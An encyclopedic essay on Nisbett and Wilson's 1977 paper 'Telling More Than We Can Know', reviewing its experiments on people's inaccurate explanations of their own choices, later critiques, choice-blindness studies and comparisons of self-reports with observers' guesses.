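# Nisbett and Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" and whether people know the causes of their own behaviour

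## What the 1977 paper claimed and the experiments behind it

People are often asked why they chose something, and they rarely have trouble answering. Social scientists rely on such answers when they ask people why they like a political candidate or a detergent, why they took up an occupation, or why they divorced. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), two social psychologists at the University of Michigan, argued that people explaining a choice usually infer a plausible cause, much as a bystander might, and mistake the inference for an observation of what happened in their own minds.

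In this literature, a verbal report is what a person says when asked about their own mind or the reasons for their behaviour. Introspection means learning about one's own mental states or processes in a way that isn't available to other people. The argument depends on separating content from process. Content is what someone is thinking, feeling or attending to, and process is the operation that produced a judgement or choice. Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. Someone asked for their mother's maiden name thinks of it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them. The name is content, and the search that found it is process. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts were about process. They accepted that people know a great deal about content, including their current sensations and the focus of their attention,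 and that people know their own emotions and plans better than an observer does.

Most readers now read the paper as a study of confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false or ungrounded explanation. Hirstein, in the *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, traces the term's technical use to the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke, who in the early 1900s applied it to the false memories of patients with severe amnesia. One of Hirstein's examples is a man, retired for twenty years, who says he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory. Later researchers extended the term to patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, and then to healthy people. For everyday confabulation, Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define the explanation as ungrounded rather than false, because someone without access to the relevant evidence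 can still be right by accident.

The 1977 paper does not use the word "confabulation". Later writers applied the term to its experiments, and it remained in use. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge*, for example, calls the paper's stockings experiment the "paradigm example" of confabulation.

### The three conclusions

Several cognitive psychologists had already claimed that people have no direct access to their higher mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson broadly agreed but thought the evidence was insufficient, because it came from research on perception and memory rather than judgement or choice. The claim also did not explain where people get their fluent answers to "why" questions about themselves, or why those answers are sometimes right, as seems likely.

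Nisbett and Wilson conclude, first, that people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or choice. Sometimes people are unaware of the stimulus, sometimes of the response, and sometimes that they made any inference. Second, people may explain their responses by applying a causal theory, a belief they already held about what kinds of things cause what kinds of responses, rather than by consulting a memory of the process. Third, some reports are correct, but even these come from causal theories that happen to fit the case rather than from direct awareness of the process.

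The third conclusion is the boldest, and it omits the "may" used in the second. It is also the hardest to support. When people name the wrong cause, their error shows that they did not observe the real one on that occasion, but it does not show that the people who got it right were also guessing. Testing that requires comparing them with outsiders who could only have been guessing, and most of the experiments in the paper do not make this comparison.

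### Evidence from earlier experiments

Nisbett and Wilson retell an older experiment, from 1931, in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. The room was full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and people easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord. After each one, Maier told them to do it a different way. He was waiting for them to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. Most people could not find this solution. When a subject had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually put one of the cords in motion. The subject typically started building the pendulum within 45 seconds.

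Maier then asked the subjects how the idea had come to them. One said, "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing a swing across a river and monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third of the subjects mentioned the moving cord, and only after persistent probing.

Maier had a way to check whether that third had really observed the cause. He had found that a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, helped nobody. Some subjects saw this useless hint before the real one, and all of them said that it had helped and that the moving cord had played no part. They credited the hint that sounds like the better reason to think of tying a weight to a cord, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply observe what prompted them. The accurate third cannot have seen the useless hint, though, and may really have noticed that the moving cord helped them.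 Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that the evidence came from a single type of problem, a spatial one, which people may find especially hard to put into words.

Bibb Latané and John Darley got a similar result when they studied why witnesses fail to help in emergencies. The more people who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely any one of them was to help. They asked their subjects, both subtly and bluntly, whether the presence of others had affected them, and the subjects persistently said no. Nisbett and Wilson themselves raised an obvious rival explanation, that people don't like to admit that something so trivial decided whether they helped a person in distress.

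A study by Goethals and Reckman bears on one part of the first conclusion, that people can fail to notice that anything happened in their minds at all. High-school students gave their opinions on busing children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later they joined a small group discussion in which a fellow student, secretly working for the experimenters, argued hard against the view the rest of the group shared. Their opinions changed considerably. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers, warning them that they would check these against the old forms. Students who had favoured busing remembered, on average, having opposed it, and no one reported that the discussion had changed their mind. People who don't know that their opinion has changed can hardly describe how it happened. This may be a failure of memory as much as of introspection, though,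 since the students misremembered their original opinions.

Much of the remaining older evidence came from experiments on how people reinterpret bodily symptoms. Some of these experiments used dummy pills, and critics dispute what the subjects failed to report.

### Nisbett and Wilson's own studies

To fill the gaps, Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small studies on ordinary judgements, with little deception. They took care that subjects knew about both the stimulus and their own response, so that subjects could miss only the link between the two.

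In the first experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were cues. "Ocean-moon", for instance, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. All eight cues made their target answers more common, on average doubling their frequency from 10% to 20%. When asked straight afterwards why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could recall nearly all of the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

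When the experimenters asked directly whether the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students said they probably had. To judge whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word:

awareness ratio = people who reported an influence ÷ people whom the cue influenced

The number of people the cue influenced can't be counted directly, so Nisbett and Wilson estimated it by subtracting the number of uncued people who gave the target word from the number of cued people who did. Suppose 20 of 100 cued people say "Tide" and 10 of 100 uncued people do. The cue then influenced about 10 people. If 15 people report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 15 ÷ 10, or 150%. The real ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence although the cue had certainly had one, and for others,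 far more people reported an influence than the cue could have affected.

The ratio is seriously limited because it compares two totals without matching them person by person. Nothing distinguishes the 10 people who said "Tide" because of the cue from the 10 who would have said it anyway. If all 15 reports come from these 20 people, at least 5 reports are right and at least 5 are wrong, but there is no way to tell which. A ratio of exactly 100% would be even less informative, since the 10 reports might all come from the people the cue had influenced, which would be perfect awareness, or all from the other 10, which would be none. The extreme values do show that people under-report and over-report influences, but the ratio cannot show that a particular student who credited the cue was guessing.

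Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident. They had been trying, without success, to influence shoppers with the smell of garments when they noticed that the garments' position had an effect. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked passersby in shops which of four articles was the best quality. In one study 378 people judged four nightgowns, and in the other 52 people judged four pairs of nylon stockings. The nightgowns differed from one another, as Bortolotti correctly notes, and only the stockings were identical, though popular retellings sometimes describe both sets that way. In both studies people favoured the right-most item. This is a position effect, a tendency to choose an item because of where it stands in a row.

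Nisbett and Wilson reported that shoppers preferred the right-most pair of stockings to the left-most by almost four to one. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the full breakdown from a paper that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1978. From left to right, the four pairs drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. With 52 shoppers, that is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people, compared with 13 each in an even split. No shopper volunteered position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it, usually with a worried glance.

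The denials show different things for the two sets of garments, because the nightgowns differed and the stockings were identical. A shopper who praised a nightgown's fabric may have been partly right, with position adding only a small influence. But a shopper who praised the knit of one pair of stockings over three identical pairs was citing a difference that did not exist, although critics have since proposed other explanations for why she cited it. Shoppers do not always favour items on the right. Nakajima and colleagues found that preference in a Japanese cafeteria and in supermarkets, but they also cite a Californian supermarket study in which shoppers favoured the middle, and a repeat of the stocking study with mixed results. Nisbett and Wilson's argument requires only that position influenced their own shoppers.

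In the study of a college teacher, some subjects seem to have reversed cause and effect. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) staged two filmed interviews with the same man, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. Most viewers of the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while a majority of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His face and accent were the same in both, so the students' overall liking for him must have affected how they judged these details. (The evidence is weaker for mannerisms, since he may well have moved differently when acting cold.) Both groups denied any such influence. Those who had seen the cold version insisted that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

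In some of the studies, people made the opposite error of crediting an influence that had no measurable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the whole scene, and others read it without the description of the messy crib, the description of the baby, or both. Leaving out a passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact the students reported, with averages differing by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Opposite effects on different readers that cancelled out in the average would not make these reports accurate, because nearly everyone claimed a change in the same direction. Students who had not read the passages predicted much the same effects that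 the readers reported.

Other subjects made the same mistake about a power saw that ran in the corridor while they watched a documentary. The noise lowered none of the film's average ratings, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one of their own. A badly focused projector had no effect either, and most viewers correctly said so. Nisbett and Wilson called this the only reasonably accurate set of reports they found. A follow-up by Wilson and Nisbett (1978) described four experiments with the same design, in which people again dismissed influences that had substantial effects and credited others that had little or none.

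Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had picked the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. But most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, many they expected to have no effect did matter, and their predictions were in general no more accurate than their subjects' reports. The selection was therefore less biased than they had intended, though a handful of situations that two psychologists thought promising is still not a fair sample of daily life. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that shoppers might have denied the role of position to avoid looking foolish, and that subjects may often have been right that something other than the manipulated stimulus mattered more. They stated that the studies do not show that people could never be accurate. To show that, an experimenter would have to interrupt a process while it was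 running, alert people beforehand to watch their own thinking, or coach them in how to do it. Nisbett and Wilson instead tested the ordinary case, in which people are asked about a choice seconds or minutes after making it.

### How causal theories produce the answers

If people do not observe the causes of their behaviour, something else must explain their errors, which are far from random. Students who only read a description of the word-pair study guessed at the effect of each cue, and their guesses tended to agree with what the actual subjects had reported. Both sets of answers ran slightly counter to the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were drawing on the same stock of beliefs. Nisbett and another colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this idea more fully in a study of judgements about a job applicant.

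Nisbett and Wilson suggested several sources for people's beliefs about the causes of behaviour. A culture supplies some as explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light changed. Others are unstated but widely shared, such as the assumption that flowers make people happy. A person may also have noticed a pattern, such as always being grouchy after a bad round of golf, although Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people see the patterns their theories lead them to expect. When people have no existing theory, they can form one by judging whether the stimulus resembles the response. Most of these theories need not be false, and people usually go wrong by applying a sound one to a case it does not fit.

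Nisbett and Wilson illustrate the procedure with a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On their account, he asks himself why people enjoy parties in general, comes up with the sensible answer that they like the company, and then quickly checks that his six worst enemies were not in the room. An observer could have done everything except the check, which depends on the man's private knowledge of who his enemies are. That knowledge gives him an advantage over the observer, but it does not let him see the process by which the guests produced his good mood.

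It follows that we can predict when people should report the causes of their responses correctly. The real cause has to be salient, so that it comes to mind, and plausible as a cause of the response. There should also be few other plausible causes that had no effect. For example, someone hit by a passing stranger will say they dislike the stranger because of the blow, and will be right. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists describe how they weigh evidence with some accuracy, which Nisbett and Wilson attribute to their having been taught what ought to count.

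Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would misreport the causes of their behaviour when the real cause was easy to overlook or seemed implausible. The standard example is an item's position in a row, which hardly anyone considers a reason to like a nightgown. They also expected people to tend to overlook the influence of things that did not happen, such as a friendly gesture that was never made, and to look for big causes behind big effects. An insomniac, for example, is more likely to blame anxiety than an overheated bedroom. Reports should be less accurate after a delay, because people forget the actual stimulus and may substitute a stereotyped explanation.

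People do not feel that they are guessing when they explain their own behaviour, and Nisbett and Wilson thought their theory had to account for that too. Part of their answer is that people confuse the content of their thoughts with the process that produced them. Maier's professor may well have pictured monkeys, and the picture may even have helped him, but it was a stage on the way to the solution and does not explain how his mind produced it. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this does not explain how he recalled his uncle's surname. Nisbett and Wilson also proposed that certainty depends on the same things that make an explanation attractive, such as a salient and plausible candidate with few competitors. An explanation can have all these features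 and still be wrong, so they offered the testable prediction that people should sometimes feel surest when they are wrong.

In daily life, people seldom discover that they are wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress to point to, and he takes his sleeplessness as proof of it. If he sleeps soundly during a very stressful week, he can conclude that the stress must have exhausted him.

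## Objections to the experiments, and the replies

The most damaging critics of the stocking study accept its results but argue that the shoppers were telling the truth when they denied that position had influenced them. Smith and Miller made this argument in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), and Newell and Shanks developed it further in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014).

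### Did position cause the choice?

A proximal cause is the thought that directly leads to a choice, while a distal cause is something earlier that led to that thought. Newell and Shanks give the example of someone who orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, a belief she holds because of something her mother told her in childhood. Even if she has forgotten her mother's advice, she correctly names the reason she acted on when she says she ordered spinach because it is healthy.

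Newell and Shanks suppose that the shoppers examined the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right, and preferred each new pair if it was no worse than the one before. The pairs were identical, so the second replaces the first as a shopper's favourite, the third replaces the second, and the fourth replaces the third. There is no fifth pair, so she chooses the fourth. She compared only quality at each step, so she can truthfully say that she chose on quality and that position played no part in her thinking. Position only set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks liken her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person.

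Some of this has support. Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in 1978 that people had inspected the stockings from left to right. Nisbett and Wilson had also guessed that a habit of shopping around made shoppers hold off on the garments they saw early, which is close to the rule. But Newell and Shanks cite no evidence that these shoppers used the rule. Taken strictly, the rule predicts that everyone will choose the last pair, and only 40% did. A looser version fits the results better. Suppose that a shopper compares each new pair with her favourite so far and, finding no real difference, switches half the time. Half of all shoppers would then end up with the fourth pair, a quarter with the third, and an eighth with each of the first two. With only 52 shoppers, the actual split of 40%, 31%, 17% and 12%, from the fourth pair to the first, is compatible with this version, but also with other explanations.

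The rule explains the shoppers' choices better than it explains the reasons they gave. A shopper who follows it meets a tie at every step, so if she were candid she would say that the pairs all seemed the same and she took the last one. The shoppers instead named one pair as the best. Newell and Shanks allow that the rule may leave people falsely believing that one item is superior, but don't explain how. The interviewers may have encouraged that belief by asking which pair was the best quality, which implies that one of them was.

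A shopper who praises the knit of the fourth pair is wrong about the stockings, which were identical, but she may be right about her reason for choosing them. If she thought the knit was finer before she chose, she has reported her proximal reason correctly. If she thought of it only when the interviewer asked why, it cannot have been her reason. The study cannot distinguish these cases. Newell and Shanks say that, to demonstrate an unconscious influence, the interviewers would have had to ask shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, and the shoppers would have had to deny it. The interviewers asked only about position, so we don't know how the shoppers would have answered that question.

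That gap raises the question of who bears the burden of proof. Some commentators on the 2014 review wanted to treat decisions as unconscious until someone shows otherwise. Shanks and Newell rejected that starting point in their response, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*. They also called forgotten distal causes "irrelevant to understanding decision making" when those causes lead to a belief the person can report. That seems right for someone who wants to follow the shopper's own reasoning, but it's wrong for a shopkeeper deciding where to put the expensive stockings. He needs to know what would change shoppers' choices, and their sincere answers would mislead him.

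### The pill studies

Critics of the dummy-pill studies doubt that the mental process people failed to report took place at all. Both main studies drew on attribution theory, the theory that people infer the causes of their own feelings and then act on the inference.

In 1966, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people electric shocks of steadily increasing intensity. They first gave some of the subjects a dummy pill and said it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are symptoms people commonly report when they receive shocks. The experimenters expected these subjects to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate more shock. These subjects took four times as much current as those who could blame only the shocks.

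An interviewer then asked the pill-takers why they had taken more shock than average. One typical answer was that the person used to build radios at 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to shocks. Most said they had been too worried about the shocks to think about the pill, and only 3 of 12 reported attributing their symptoms to it. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, participants typically found it interesting and thought that many people probably would reason that way, though they themselves had not. The three who reported attributing their symptoms to the pill are unlikely to account for the result alone. If the fourfold difference is a simple average, and the other nine took no more current than the comparison group, those three would have had to take about thirteen times as much as that group.

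Michael Storms and Nisbett tried something similar with insomniacs in 1970. After two ordinary nights, the insomniacs took a dummy pill before bed for two nights. The experimenters told some of them that it would make them alert and warm and speed up their heart. They expected this group to blame the pill, rather than their worries, for feeling agitated, and so to fall asleep sooner. They told others that the pill would calm them. If these people still felt agitated, they might conclude that their worries were especially bad. The first group reported falling asleep 28% sooner than before, and the second 42% later, while an untreated group did not change. People in the first group explained that they always slept better later in the week, that an exam had gone well, or that things were improving with a girlfriend. Almost all of them insisted they had forgotten about the pills as soon as they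 had taken them.

Nisbett and Wilson also wrote to researchers on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people who do something unpleasant without a good reason feel uncomfortable and change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. Philip Zimbardo replied that he could not remember any subject describing "the process of dissonance reduction that we knew to have occurred". Subjects who had agreed to eat a grasshopper told him it was just no big deal.

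The critics object to Zimbardo's certainty. Researchers had only inferred the process from the behaviour it was supposed to explain, and when subjects failed to recognise it, one possible conclusion was that it had not happened. Smith and Miller suspected that the 1977 paper served partly to protect attribution theory from this conclusion, because if people cannot report the inferences it describes, their failure to report them is not evidence against the theory.

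Nisbett and Wilson anticipated this objection, writing that even if some other process produced the results, something about the manipulated stimulus must have made the difference between the groups, and the subjects did not mention that stimulus. The logic is sound, since an insomniac who credits his exam result for falling asleep has overlooked the pill, however it affected him. But the reply holds only if the pill really did help people fall asleep, and attempts to repeat the insomnia study went badly.

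Kellogg and Baron (1975), in *Attribution theory, insomnia, and the reverse placebo effect*, tested 42 insomniacs using what they considered a more accurate measure of sleep. The group they treated like the original "arousal" group did not fall asleep sooner, but showed an ordinary placebo reaction, responding as the pill's description suggested. Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio (1976), in *The power of suggestion*, expected to reproduce the original effect in 48 insomniacs, at least when they described the pills as affecting arousal rather than sleep itself, but they found ordinary suggestion effects with both descriptions. Hefler and Lisman (1978) subtitled their own attempt *A Replication Failure*. The first two papers appeared before Nisbett and Wilson's, which presents the original result without mentioning them.

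So the insomniacs in the 1970 study may have been right to leave the pill out of their explanations. These failures do not bear directly on the shock study, but its interviews covered only twelve people.

### Were the questions fair?

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and incomplete. They also argued that the new experiments were undermined by demand characteristics, the cues from which subjects work out what an experimenter wants to hear. The film study is especially open to this objection because the experimenter apologised for the noise of the power saw before asking whether it had affected people's ratings, and a student might well have said yes to be agreeable. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that something like this could have contributed to the reports of influences that had no effect.

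Demand effects don't explain the shoppers' answers in the stocking study so easily. Asking whether position affected their choice would, if anything, hint that it did, yet the shoppers said it had not. Critics can argue instead that the shoppers feared looking foolish, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson also conceded. Either bias is plausible, but a critic who assumes that subjects were agreeable in one study and stubborn in another should have independent evidence of both.

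Smith and Miller objected, more basically, that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes people supposedly cannot report, and that they stated their thesis in a way nothing could refute. If anything a person can report, such as the professor's monkeys, is classed as content rather than process because it can be reported, and every correct answer is attributed to a theory that happened to be right, then no report could count as evidence that people have access to their mental processes.

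Smith and Miller also objected that subjects could not have known the causes as Nisbett and Wilson defined them. In the *Rabbit, Run* study, for example, each student had read only one version of the scene and could not have known by introspection how they would have rated the other. This is a good reason not to expect correct answers, but it is less of an excuse for the many students who said that the messy-crib passage had increased the scene's impact, since they could have said they didn't know.

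Peter White published a "refutation" of Nisbett and Wilson in 1980. In 1987 he called their proposal "at present untestable", in a passage that Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. He wrote that nobody had clearly defined the distinction between process and content, or could establish how much introspective access, "whatever that is", contributed to a given report.

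The charge of unfalsifiability is not entirely fair, because Nisbett and Wilson did propose a test. They would credit people with awareness of a cause only if their reports were more accurate than the guesses of outsiders given a general description of the situation. White argued that accuracy is not a reliable sign of access, since someone might observe part of a process and still describe it badly, or might describe it well by guessing. The test can therefore show whether people's reports are more accurate than outsiders' guesses, but not where the reports come from.

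Newell and Shanks tried to say what a fair test of awareness would look like. They proposed four criteria:

- **Reliability:** the answers should not depend on things that leave the behaviour itself unchanged, such as a wish to please the experimenter.
- **Relevance:** the questions should concern only information that bore on the behaviour.
- **Immediacy:** the questions should come during the behaviour, if they do not disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
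- **Sensitivity:** people should have the best conditions for remembering, for example the same cues that prompted the behaviour.

Maier's experiment with the two cords can be criticised for the delay before he asked about the hint. By then his subjects had thought of the pendulum, built it and caught the other cord. Some may have noticed the moving cord and then forgotten it in the excitement of solving the problem. Subjects who had also seen the useless hint had to distinguish between two similar events. Nisbett and Wilson themselves wrote in their discussion of subliminal perception that "we can perceive without remembering".

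The word-pair experiment holds up better because the students answered immediately and still remembered the pairs. One could defend the students by saying that "ocean-moon" was only a distal cause, which brought Tide to mind. But "my mother uses Tide" is also a claim about why Tide came to mind, and the students offered it readily.

The relevance criterion is the hardest to apply, because a researcher has to know what caused a choice before deciding which questions about it are relevant. In the stocking study, the two sides disagree about that cause. Two commentators, Sher and Winkielman, recast the issue as one about cognition and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), and challenged Newell and Shanks to describe a mind in which the two could never separate. Newell and Shanks declined, accepting that people could in theory make decisions on grounds they cannot report, but maintained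 that this happens much less than psychologists assume. They also agreed with Sher and Winkielman that researchers in this field have a perverse incentive. A study of unconscious influence succeeds when subjects appear unaware, so a crude test of awareness helps the researcher get that result.

Ogilvie and Carruthers, two other commentators, raised the opposite worry, that a report can be accurate even though the person put it together after the decision. Shanks and Newell conceded this, and added that even when people report their knowledge at the time of a decision, it is hard to show that the knowledge caused the decision. Stricter questioning may therefore show that people know more than Nisbett and Wilson thought, but it cannot by itself show that people used that knowledge.

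*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, December 2025) argues that researchers wrongly treat the psychological causes of a decision as the target of introspection, when the proper target is the decision process itself. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself or thinking back. On this view, a shopper could be well aware of comparing the stockings, hesitating and settling on a pair, yet have no idea what caused her to choose it. That may defend introspection, but it does little to support the answers people give to "why" questions. Those questions ask about causes, and if introspection does not reveal causes, the shopper's answer has to come from somewhere else, which is much of what Nisbett and Wilson claimed.

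### Reasons for choices people did not make

Most of these disputes arise because nobody can observe what caused a choice. One way around the problem is to study people in situations arranged so that their explanations will be wrong. The classic cases are split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a snow scene on the side that reached only his right hemisphere, which could not speak, and a chicken's claw on the side that reached his left. With his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, he picked out a picture of a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The usual interpretation is that he invented this reason because his speaking hemisphere had not received the image of the snow. That hemisphere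 may receive more information than this interpretation assumes, however. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients who could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, though they could not compare items across its two halves. Split-brain patients are also few and have unusual brains, so they are a weak guide to how everyone else explains a purchase.

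Johansson and colleagues wanted a comparable case in healthy people. In an experiment published in 2005, they showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they then asked for reasons, and on a few of these they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, counting both objections at the time and suspicions reported in a later interview. The researchers called this failure choice blindness. Participants who missed a swap went on to explain why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

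A second study gave similar results. Eighty people each judged 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds for each pair, and explained six of their choices. The experimenters had swapped the faces in three of those six, and participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. One participant said of a swapped face, "Well it is the eyes, I like big eyes", and another said the woman reminded them of a good friend.

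Johansson and colleagues then looked for any sign that distinguished these explanations from explanations of real choices. In the first study, independent raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. In the second, the researchers counted pauses, laughter, hedges such as "I think" and many other features. Explanations of swapped choices contained no more hesitation than the others. When the experimenters encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, the explanations of real choices did contain slightly more nouns (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the recordings from the first study, and in about fifty comparisons one would expect two or three to reach the usual threshold for significance by chance.

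The argument about proximal causes doesn't apply to these explanations, because nobody can have chosen a face for its big eyes if they chose the other face. But the swap shows less about the original choice. Perhaps the participant really does like big eyes, and chose the first face for them too. Or people may ordinarily observe their reasons, and guess only when a trick has left them with nothing to observe. Explanations of swapped and unswapped choices would sound alike if people invented both, but they might also sound alike if those for unswapped choices were true and the others were fluent mistakes. The finding does show that people can't easily tell the two apart by listening or by counting words. Missing the swap is also partly a failure to remember a stranger's face after seeing it for a few seconds.

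Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), repeated the card trick, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped the participant go back over the moment of choosing and describe it in detail, instead of simply asking for reasons. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right guidance. Nisbett and Wilson had left room for such a result, since they had not coached their own subjects. A simpler explanation is that participants who have just spent several minutes describing a choice probably remember the chosen face better, and can therefore spot the swap even if they don't know why the face appealed to them.

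## Whether people explain their own choices better than observers do

Someone who correctly names the cause of a choice may have observed it or guessed it, and the answer alone does not show which. An observer comparison can help separate the two by testing whether people report the causes of their own responses more accurately than observers who have comparable information. If they do, they have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that an observer with the same public evidence could not match. Nisbett and Wilson proposed this test for awareness because an observer can often give the same correct report.

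The test is more informative when people beat the observers than when they match them, because people who do better must know something the observers don't. If the two groups do equally well, people may be guessing about themselves, or they may be observing a cause that is also easy to guess. For example, a cook who drops a hot pan feels the pain that made him let go, and anyone watching would give the same reason. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* makes a related objection, that similarity between subjects' and observers' answers is a confounded test of access.

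### The job applicant

Nisbett and Bellows ran the comparison in 1977. They asked women to read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, and they varied five facts between readers. The file either mentioned or left out that the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Readers also expected to meet either her or a different applicant.

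Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. The reader then said how the facts had influenced each rating. The observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence how much they liked her.

Nisbett and Bellows measured a fact's true effect by comparing the average ratings of readers who had seen it with those of readers who had not. They correlated the true effects with the average reports. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

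| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The observers' guesses about intelligence correlated 0.98 with the true effects, so the observers did as well as the readers without having read the file. On the other three judgements, they did about as badly as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this pattern. People learn from their culture that good grades are a sign of intelligence, but they learn no clear rule about how spilling coffee affects how flexible someone seems. Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing the other combinations "with malice aforethought", because earlier research had found that some of the facts had implausible effects. For example, people rate someone more favourably when they expect to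 meet them.

These correlations are much less precise than they look, because each is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact. With five pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual threshold. By the standard formula, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The study therefore can't establish that the readers knew nothing about what shaped their judgements of sympathy. On intelligence, both groups scored so close to perfect that the readers could hardly have done better than the observers.

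Averaging also hides what individual readers knew. Suppose the spilled coffee made five readers like the applicant two points more and another five like her two points less, and all ten reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero. An observer who guessed that the coffee made no difference would match both averages yet be wrong about every reader. The table is better evidence that shared beliefs influenced the readers' average answers, since readers and observers made much the same mistakes about liking.

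### Scoring people one at a time

Smith and Miller obtained the data and compared each reader's reports with her own ratings. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) reports that readers who called a fact influential tended to give above-average ratings on that item. The correlations were small but significant, and Smith and Miller considered them clear evidence of access. Another explanation is that a reader who knew she had rated the applicant highly may have inferred that the credentials must have impressed her. An observer who knew her rating could have drawn the same inference, but the observers in this study did not know it.

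In a better test, the same person makes many judgements while the facts vary, so that researchers can work out what influenced that person. The observers also need to see those judgements, because people might learn about themselves by watching their own behaviour. MacCoun reviews several early studies of this kind.

In 1981, Wright and Rip asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges that differed on five factors. They then reported how desirable they had found each feature and estimated the same for their relatives. Self-reports accounted for 40% more of the variance than the relatives' estimates, even though the relatives were unusually well-informed observers who had known each other for years and had just done the same task. Kraut and Lewis (1982) found a smaller advantage. Their subjects' reports correlated 0.42 with the actual influences on their judgements,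 but only 0.15 once the researchers had statistically removed what naive observers expected, so most of the subjects' accuracy did not require inside knowledge.

Studies of mood gave the opposite result. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women's beliefs about what had affected their mood differed greatly from the effects found in their records, and observers gave almost the same answers as the women. Wilson and two colleagues obtained similar results in 1982. MacCoun suggests that two months was too long for the women to remember what was on their minds each day.

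In MacCoun's own experiment, students rated 32 fictitious people described by five traits, and observers listened to recordings of the students at work and saw their ratings. The students' reports of what had influenced them were more accurate than chance but, again, not reliably more accurate than the observers'. The groups contained only 5 to 11 people, and each person's accuracy score came from five traits, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

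### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reported the largest of these tests in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies, two on choices between homes to rent and one on choices between films. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, described in a table by nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality or a film's plot and dialogue. The home choices were hypothetical, but people in the film study had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered and what method they had used to decide.

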